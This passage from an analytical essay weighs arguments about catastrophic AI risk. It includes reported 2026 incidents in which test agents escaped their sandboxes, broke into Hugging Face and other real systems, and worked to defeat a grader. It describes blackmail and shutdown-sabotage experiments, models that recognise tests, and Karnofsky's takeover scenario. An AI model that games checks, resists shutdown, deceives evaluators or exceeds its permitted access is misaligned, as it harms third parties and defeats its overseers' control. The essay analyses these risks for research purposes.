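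Answering that would require knowing how much damage a society can take, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh leaves this to later research. She responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because real societies are complex and people can use the model to decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

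Such monitoring would be useful whether or not her hypothesis is true, since blackouts and banking crises are worth preventing anyway. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can resemble the world in its complexity and still make no prediction that could be proved wrong. Without a threshold, we can't tell whether a society that survives another decade is resilient or ten years closer to collapse. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes one possible test. Some systems recover from small shocks more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. Researchers have looked for this slowing in lakes and in records of the ancient climate, where they can compare many similar cases or use very long series of measurements. But there is only one global civilisation, and its good records cover about a century. Kasirzadeh concludes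 that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but having no reason to rank two dangers isn't evidence that they are equally likely.

### Can societies repair the damage fast enough?

Accumulation also requires that harm arrives faster than people can repair it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a society suffers 10 units of damage a year and each year repairs 20 per cent of the damage left from earlier years. The total rises towards 50 units and stays there, because repair then removes 10 units a year. If collapse begins at 80 units, the society never collapses, however long the harms continue. If the repair rate then drops to 10 per cent, the total climbs towards 100 units and passes 80 in about nine years, even though the society still suffers only 10 units of new damage a year.

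The most dangerous effects of AI may therefore be those that weaken a society's ability to repair damage. Newspapers reported Robodebt's faults long before a court stopped it. Propaganda that makes people distrust every court and newspaper would do more lasting harm than a faulty program, because it would make later faults harder to correct. This is the strongest reason to take Kasirzadeh's hypothesis seriously, and it explains why Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give so much attention to polarisation.

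Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group say much more about how damage reinforces itself than about how people respond to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of both, Jedlička (2026) argues that they leave out resistance, conflict and differences between countries. People who lose their jobs organise, and governments with strong labour protections may absorb the shock better. Among his historical examples, the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811 and 1812 did not stop the spread of power looms, but the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 won limits on how studios could use AI. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer to him, since they expect countries that hold back on AI to fall behind competitors, and AI-equipped police to make protest less effective.

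Resistance does not always make a society safer, either. Jedlička himself thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost out to it. He thinks this conflict could begin before the most advanced systems exist, because people will act on what they expect. In terms of the invented figures, it might raise both the yearly damage and the rate of repair.

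AI could also improve repair. It could find flaws in software before attackers do, detect an outbreak early or help engineers restart a power grid. With the same yearly damage of 10 units, raising the rate of repair from 20 to 25 per cent would lower the total from 50 units to 40. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries in a diagram of accumulative risk, but assumes that fragility increases overall. Whether that is true of AI depends on how the damage it does compares with the repairs it makes possible, and no one has yet measured both for even a single country.

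## Capable agents that fall short of superintelligence

The perfect storm and gradual disempowerment would both need better agents than those of 2026, but even those agents don't fit the slogan's contrast between stupid machines and clever ones. People give unreliable automation its authority, while the fear about superintelligence is that it would take authority nobody had given it. In July 2026, agents well short of superintelligence did this on a small scale. OpenAI was testing their computer security skills when they got out of the test environment and broke into another company's servers to improve their scores. The break-in was skilful but pointless, because the agents had misjudged how OpenAI was scoring them.

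### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

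Cheating is one reason these agents' capabilities are hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods more often than any other public model tested the same way. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

An agent with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it will complete about 80 per cent of five-hour tasks, but 99 per cent only of tasks that take about 14 minutes. An employer who can accept one failure in a hundred could therefore leave this agent unchecked for only about 14 minutes, even though it can sometimes do two days' work.

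Real work also seems harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 72.6 per cent on a test of using ordinary computer programs and took roughly 40 minutes per task. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, could solve extremely hard problems but often could not work out what the user wanted.

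These agents can be excellent at finding a method for reaching a goal but poor at judging whether they should use that method. They are unlike Dennett's clueless machines, and they are also far from outperforming people at nearly everything.

### The incidents of 2026

The July break-in began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack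 (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

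The exercises were part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also reinforced some complicated forms of cheating. And OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, including monitoring that it later estimated would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

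Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise without solving it, so they did not need Hugging Face's data to get the answers. METR and Redwood concluded that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic marker worked, so they could stop it from rejecting those answers. But the effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the marker did not make the check they were trying to evade.

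The break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported six runs in which Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

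Anthropic and its testing partner had told the models they had no internet connection but had left one on by mistake. The models therefore began attacking real targets as part of the exercise. The mistake doesn't fully explain why the attacks continued. The oldest of the three models stated in its written reasoning that its target was real and carried on in all four of its runs. The newest stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though three incidents are too few to show a trend.

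The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

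AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so that there seemed to be no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately. Nine of the ten runs that went wrong used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

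*AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models got into real systems during tests, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them. Some incidents involved no break-in. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in October that one of its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

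### Takeover without superintelligence

In 2015, much of the alarm about AI concerned an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. That year, in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher, argued that AI able to do most human tasks would be an existential danger even if such an explosion were impossible. Companies and governments would compete to build the most powerful systems. Almost any goal would give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. It is hard to write down everything people care about, and even a system that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them. With internet access, it could copy itself onto thousands of computers. Slow human institutions might not keep up with it even if it took years to improve.

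Krakovna's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it still allows for superintelligence, because she expects developers to keep improving AI until it reaches physical limits, probably well above human ability. It therefore supports the claim that slow progress is also dangerous more strongly than the claim that lesser systems are enough to cause a catastrophe. Her point about containment also applies to lesser systems, and OpenAI's experience partly confirms it. But the most capable models of 2026 need specialised chips, so an agent could not simply spread across ordinary computers as a virus does. No model copied itself elsewhere in any of Anthropic's cases.

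Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his argument on the number of AIs instead. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes AI that can do roughly what a person can do remotely from a computer, and no more. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky divides the computation used in training by what one copy uses in a year, and estimates that the system's owner could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. He argues that if they worked together against humanity, they could win.

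Karnofsky's estimate depends on how much computing power each copy needs. The agents that drove the attack on Hugging Face used an exceptionally large amount to reason about their tasks. If every copy needed a hundred times as much as he assumed, 300 million copies would shrink to 3 million, which is still a very large number. Large numbers can make up for unreliability. If 700 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a system, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

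Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate, "for some weird reason", and leaves the explanation to other essays. This assumption looked far-fetched until July 2026, when the OpenAI agents pooled their work across separate tasks without being told to, and some risked failing their own exercise to help the group. But they also got in one another's way, and one agent dropped its objection to an unauthorised action after another posted only "GO". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents also had nearly the same goal, because they were all sitting the same exam. Hundreds of millions of agents doing different jobs for different owners would need some other reason to unite against people. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between rival owners won't help if their AIs side with each other, but that argument depends on the same assumption.

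AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and buildings. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could bribe, threaten or persuade people to rent property and servers for them, or could hide inside a company's own computers while appearing to work normally. Later they could control robots and weapons. Each step is conceivable, since criminals already do some of these things, but any human helper might reveal the plan, and building factories takes time. Sotos's point that a clever plan still needs physical means is stronger here, because Karnofsky's AIs are no cleverer than the people trying to stop them.

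The hardest question is how people would respond. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people wait to act until they have a real chance of overthrowing the government. The agents at OpenAI did not wait, and they posted tens of thousands of messages and overloaded one of the company's systems. METR and Redwood found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even with these traces, OpenAI took more than seven weeks from the first sighting to find out what was happening. It would presumably have taken longer if the agents had been trying to hide.

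Karnofsky's argument offers little support to people who worry mainly about the harms of existing software. He considers civilisation robust, since it survived two world wars, and says that if unemployment and misinformation were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working on global poverty.

Some people in online discussions of AI risk argue that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe will be only just able to do so. They draw an analogy with human evolution. Humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilisation, because the first species able to build one did so before evolution had produced anything more intelligent. If more capable AI is likewise harder to create, AI that is barely able to cause a catastrophe should come first, and superintelligence will come too late to matter.

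How capable the first AI able to cause a catastrophe would be depends partly on the size of the steps by which AI improves. Suppose a catastrophe requires a capability of 100 on an invented scale. If each new system is 1 per cent better than the last, the first to pass 100 will be no higher than 101. If each is twice as good, it could be almost 200. The steps could be large if AI takes over much of AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests this may be starting to happen.

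A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't establish where the threshold is. The argument doesn't depend on large numbers of copies or coordination, but the threshold depends on how much physical power AI can reach and how well people respond. If only a superintelligence could overcome human resistance, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe would be a superintelligence, although only just. The threshold could also fall if people connected agents directly to power grids and weapons, because less capable agents could then do more damage. An agent able to cause a catastrophe may not do so at once. If it had a slim chance of success and expected to improve, it would do better to wait, and by the time it acted it could be far above the threshold.

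### Weak safeguards or an early loss of control?

One reading of the incidents is that companies ran powerful software with poor safeguards. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *'Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame'* (2026), says that an agent that misbehaves is nearly always doing what its developers optimised it to do, in a way they failed to foresee. He recommends strict permissions, isolated test environments and legal liability. Tenable sells security products, so he has an interest in this view. Anthropic also has an interest in it, and describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend.

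If this reading is right, incidents should become rarer as companies isolate and monitor their tests, even as agents become more capable. They should also occur mostly where safeguards are off. The evidence so far fits the second prediction fairly well. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT customers, its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

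On the other reading, the incidents are an early form of the loss of control that people fear from superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes this view in the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The break-in meets only part of this definition. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, but it had failed to constrain them. When its security staff rebuilt the system that hosted the first message board, the agents had a new one within days.

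If this second reading is right, incidents will continue after companies fix the known faults, because better agents will find new ways round better safeguards. The incidents should also become harder to detect, and agents should increasingly collect passwords and access that would be useful for almost any purpose. Some of OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access for the group. But all three organisations traced the behaviour to the tasks they had set, and Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

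The evidence since the summer is inconclusive. In an OpenAI test modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That suggests that training can correct the behaviour, but only in situations like the one OpenAI had just studied. Mowshowitz finds that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra often goes beyond what its users asked for. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them. The company suspects that this behaviour came from training meant to help models resist manipulation.

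Counts of incidents also don't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded about 340 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak in March. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list by the company Manifold Security with only 59 incidents in fifteen months. The two organisations must be counting very different things. Manifold also found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, so many incidents from October and November may not be disclosed until 2027.

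On either reading, none of these incidents came close to an existential scale. The damage was stolen passwords, exposed data, disrupted services and a lot of cleanup. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the agents in all these incidents ran on computers that their owners could switch off.

The two readings are also compatible. Under the same test conditions at AISI, Mythos 5 misbehaved several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model matters. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows that safeguards matter too. But if safeguards make each agent a hundred times less likely to cause an incident and companies then run a hundred times as many agents, the number of incidents stays the same. OpenAI's staff could also still read the reasoning of the agents they tested and had already seen their tricks. Safeguards may work less well against agents that are better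 at finding weaknesses than the people who designed the safeguards.

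## The case for putting superintelligence first

OpenAI could repair its test environment after the July break-in because its staff eventually worked out what the agents had done. People who put superintelligence first worry about a system that its makers could neither understand nor stop. They argue that people can probably build a superintelligence, perhaps soon, and that its goals may differ from ours. A superintelligence with different goals could defeat attempts to correct it, and humanity would then permanently lose control of its future. They conclude that safeguards have to be in place before anyone builds one.

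Supporters of this argument differ in how confident they are. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI over the next century at one in ten, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom set out two of the argument's central ideas but claimed only that they point to potential dangers.

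### Why there might be no second attempt

A limited program with a fault does not resist repair, and engineers can use each failure to find what went wrong. Boeing, for example, rewrote MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, after two crashes. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might understand what the engineers were trying to do and work against them. If it succeeded, nobody could use what they had learned.

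Suppose, for illustration, that any new safeguard has a 70 per cent chance of working. If engineers can replace the ones that fail, they will need about 1.4 attempts on average and will almost certainly succeed within five. If the first failure is fatal, they have a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Ord similarly argues that humanity usually manages danger by trial and error, which doesn't work for existential risks because an existential catastrophe allows no recovery. An engineered pandemic could be just as irreversible, so superintelligence differs mainly in that it might actively resist human control.

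Yudkowsky and Soares compare making superintelligence safe to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they cannot reach it once it is in space, and many probes have failed despite careful work. Similarly, developers can practise on AI systems too weak to overpower anyone, but their safeguards have to work the first time on a system that could.

One objection is that people can still learn a great deal from weaker systems. If AI improves in small steps, developers will see many failures of gradually increasing seriousness, and the July break-in was a lesson that did fairly little harm. But how much they learn depends on whether dangerous systems misbehave where developers can see it. Suppose a company tests 100 models, ten of which have dangerous goals. Eight of the ten misbehave during the tests, and two recognise the tests and behave well. Discarding the eight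 cuts the share of dangerous models from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the remaining two can recognise the tests, so more tests of the same kind will not find them.

Some evidence suggests that models can recognise tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions. Across their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness explained part of the improvement. They could detect the awareness only because they could read the model's reasoning.

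The loss is easier to see as permanent if a superintelligence causes it than in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Survivors of an ordinary collapse would face hunger and ruined infrastructure, but nothing would be trying to stop them from rebuilding. A superintelligence that wanted to keep control would have a reason to stop them, and it would not grow old or need a successor. This argument rests on what such a system could do, and nobody has observed anything like it. Human extinction would be permanent whatever happened to the machine afterwards.

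### How soon it might come

Most people in this debate accept that superintelligence is possible in principle. The human brain is a physical object that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, and there is no obvious reason it should be the upper limit of intelligence. They disagree much more about when superintelligence might arrive, and the main surveys cover weaker systems.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave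 an 80 per cent chance. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The median date for "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent).

The panel may be too cautious about the near future. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete 80 per cent of the time would be 3.4 hours long. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

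The research group AI Impacts asked 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two answers ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the previous survey. Neither date deserves much weight when a change of wording can move the answer by half a century. The answers also date from December 2024, although AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026.

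The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly taking over AI research, expects much faster progress. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. One of them gives a 60 per cent chance that by January 2030 the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. That forecast assumes that only technical difficulty slows progress, so a delay caused by a pause or a new law would not make it wrong.

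None of these forecasts is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is a much higher standard. People who expect superintelligence soon usually think AI will advance quickly from the forecast capabilities to that standard by taking over AI research.

### When AI does AI research

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that the first machine more intelligent than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as they could keep it under control.

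*Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016 based on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that initially makes 40 research breakthroughs a year, each of which makes it 10 per cent faster. The first takes about nine days, the next just over eight, and so on. However many breakthroughs there are, these intervals never add up to more than about 100 days. In practice, the process would stop at some physical limit.

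The example assumes that every breakthrough takes the same amount of work. If each takes 10 per cent more work than the last, the two effects cancel out and the AI continues to make one breakthrough every nine days. If each takes 15 per cent more, progress slows. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that good ideas usually become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

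But that figure doesn't rule out an explosion. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If every doubling of computing power also doubled the amount of research AI could do, research effort would grow much faster than the amount needed for each doubling.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Research also requires experiments, chips and factories, and faster thinking does not speed all of these up equally. Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project and AI makes coding four times as fast. The project then goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

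Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In surveys of its staff, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, though. When METR measured programmers' speed, it found a gain of between 4 and 20 per cent, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

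No company has shown that its overall progress has doubled in speed and stayed that fast. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, with no sign of the pace doubling in 2026. Researchers have also built systems that rewrite their own code, including changes that make them better at rewriting it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. METR (2025) noted that people also disagree about whether the measurements imply an economic transformation.

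People inside the companies nonetheless take the possibility seriously. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and colleagues. An intelligence explosion could leave little time to prepare. The 2016 FAQ illustrates this with a colony on Mars. If 100 settlers double in number every 20 years and the planet can support 10 billion people, they will take more than 500 years to fill it, but only about eight of those years will remain when it is three-quarters full.

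The example shows the danger of waiting until a problem is visible, but preparing very early also has a drawback. When the FAQ appeared, no AI could pass a reading test for six-year-olds, so anyone designing safeguards for superintelligence had to guess what it would be like. Researchers can now test their ideas on capable agents, which makes the work more useful even if those agents turn out to be imperfect models of later systems.

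### Whether its goals would differ from ours

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both versions are about which machines are possible, not how likely developers are to build them.

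Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final goal, so very different agents are likely to share them. An agent whose only goal is to count grains of sand can't count them if it is shut down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It is also more likely to finish counting if it still wants to count tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals. Repairing a misaligned system means changing its goals, so this second incentive is the main theoretical reason to expect such a system to resist repair. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals to become a partner that others could trust.

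Grace argues that both ideas apply most clearly to a machine that always does whatever best serves one fixed goal, and no real system is like that. Software could run a house or a company's advertising using a large set of learned responses, without searching for unexpected ways to advance a goal. Companies may prefer such software, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in ways nobody foresaw.

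This described AI better in 2022, when Grace wrote it, than it does now. Companies have since spent heavily on agents that search for their own solutions, and the OpenAI agents in July found a route to their goal that nobody had planned for. Grace also objected that only goals extending far into the future give a machine much reason to take over the world, and this objection holds up better. Someone trying to win a timed game of chess, for example, should not spend the time getting rich to pay for better coaching. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they had long-term goals.

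Grace also questions whether a machine's goals would differ from ours enough to matter. People disagree about values and still live together, so a machine with slightly different values might be no worse than a stranger. She adds that machines can learn complicated things well from examples. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one item out of a list of human values, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose also ruins a drawing of a face, but programs trained on photographs almost never make that mistake.

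A weakness of the comparison with faces is that we can see whether a generated face has a nose, but we can only infer a machine's goals from its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that developers grow neural networks through training rather than designing them part by part, so they can't look up the goal in the finished system. Grace herself accepts that a model which understood its situation and pretended to share our values could have almost any goal.

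Experiments show that models sometimes act against the wishes of the people in charge of them. In 2025 Anthropic gave models a fictional job handling a company's email, where they could read that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. In a version that asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figures do not measure how often a model would do this in real use.

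In the same year, Palisade Research, another group that studies AI risks, told models that their computer would shut down before they had finished a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. This looks like instrumental convergence, since the model could not finish the problems after a shutdown. But two researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task, so confusion about the instructions may explain much of it.

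Results can also differ sharply between tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test modelled on the break-in, Astra had done better than Sol. People have therefore observed misaligned behaviour, but it is still a prediction that a superintelligence would have stable, long-term goals that conflict with ours.

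### Whether people could still stop it

The step from a hostile superintelligence to a human defeat has the least direct evidence behind it, because humanity has never faced a more intelligent opponent. Supporters often compare people with other animals, noting that people keep lions in zoos even though lions are stronger. Grace thinks this comparison gives individual intelligence too much credit. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from another continent. Most of the difference comes from what millions of people have learned, shared and built. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann. So a machine somewhat better than any one person should not be able to outdo a whole society.

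Grace's point is strongest against a single machine only slightly above human level. The hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky describes would be more like a society. Grace also expects AI to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, although it might lack rights, money and practical knowledge that nobody has written down. A true superintelligence would start much further ahead, but some tasks leave little room for improvement. It could not beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and might not predict the weather much further ahead than we can. Sotos's point that plans need physical means also applies to a superintelligence.

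The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Factories took some forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because new methods have to become products and then people and institutions have to change how they work. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People can make AI more capable without giving it more power, and can keep control through audits, monitoring and limited permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that interpreted instructions in disastrous ways would fail at small tasks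 first, so nobody would trust it with large ones.

This is a good account of how organisations adopt software they can choose to refuse. It applies less well to a system that takes access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did, because such a system does not need customers to reorganise their work first. A machine that could recognise tests might also perform small tasks perfectly and misbehave only when given a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had not used the monitoring it gives its customers, and that better controls would have stopped the agents sooner. The disagreement is then about whether controls can improve as fast as the systems they are meant to contain.

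They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI outdid professional canvassers at getting people to give to charity are some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. But giving to charity isn't clearly against a person's interests, and persuading someone to hand over a power station would be much harder.

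### What the risk estimates measure

AI Impacts also asked researchers for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which quotes the question, gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, who now publish less.

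Supporters of this argument often cite the survey, but its question does not mention superintelligence. It measures fear of AI's worst outcomes without identifying which kind of system would cause them. Someone who feared gradual disempowerment by competent but ordinary AI could answer 30 per cent and think superintelligence irrelevant.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks, from false information to dangerous capabilities. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 if present practices continued. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. These answers give good reason to worry about AI in the next few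 years, but they are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

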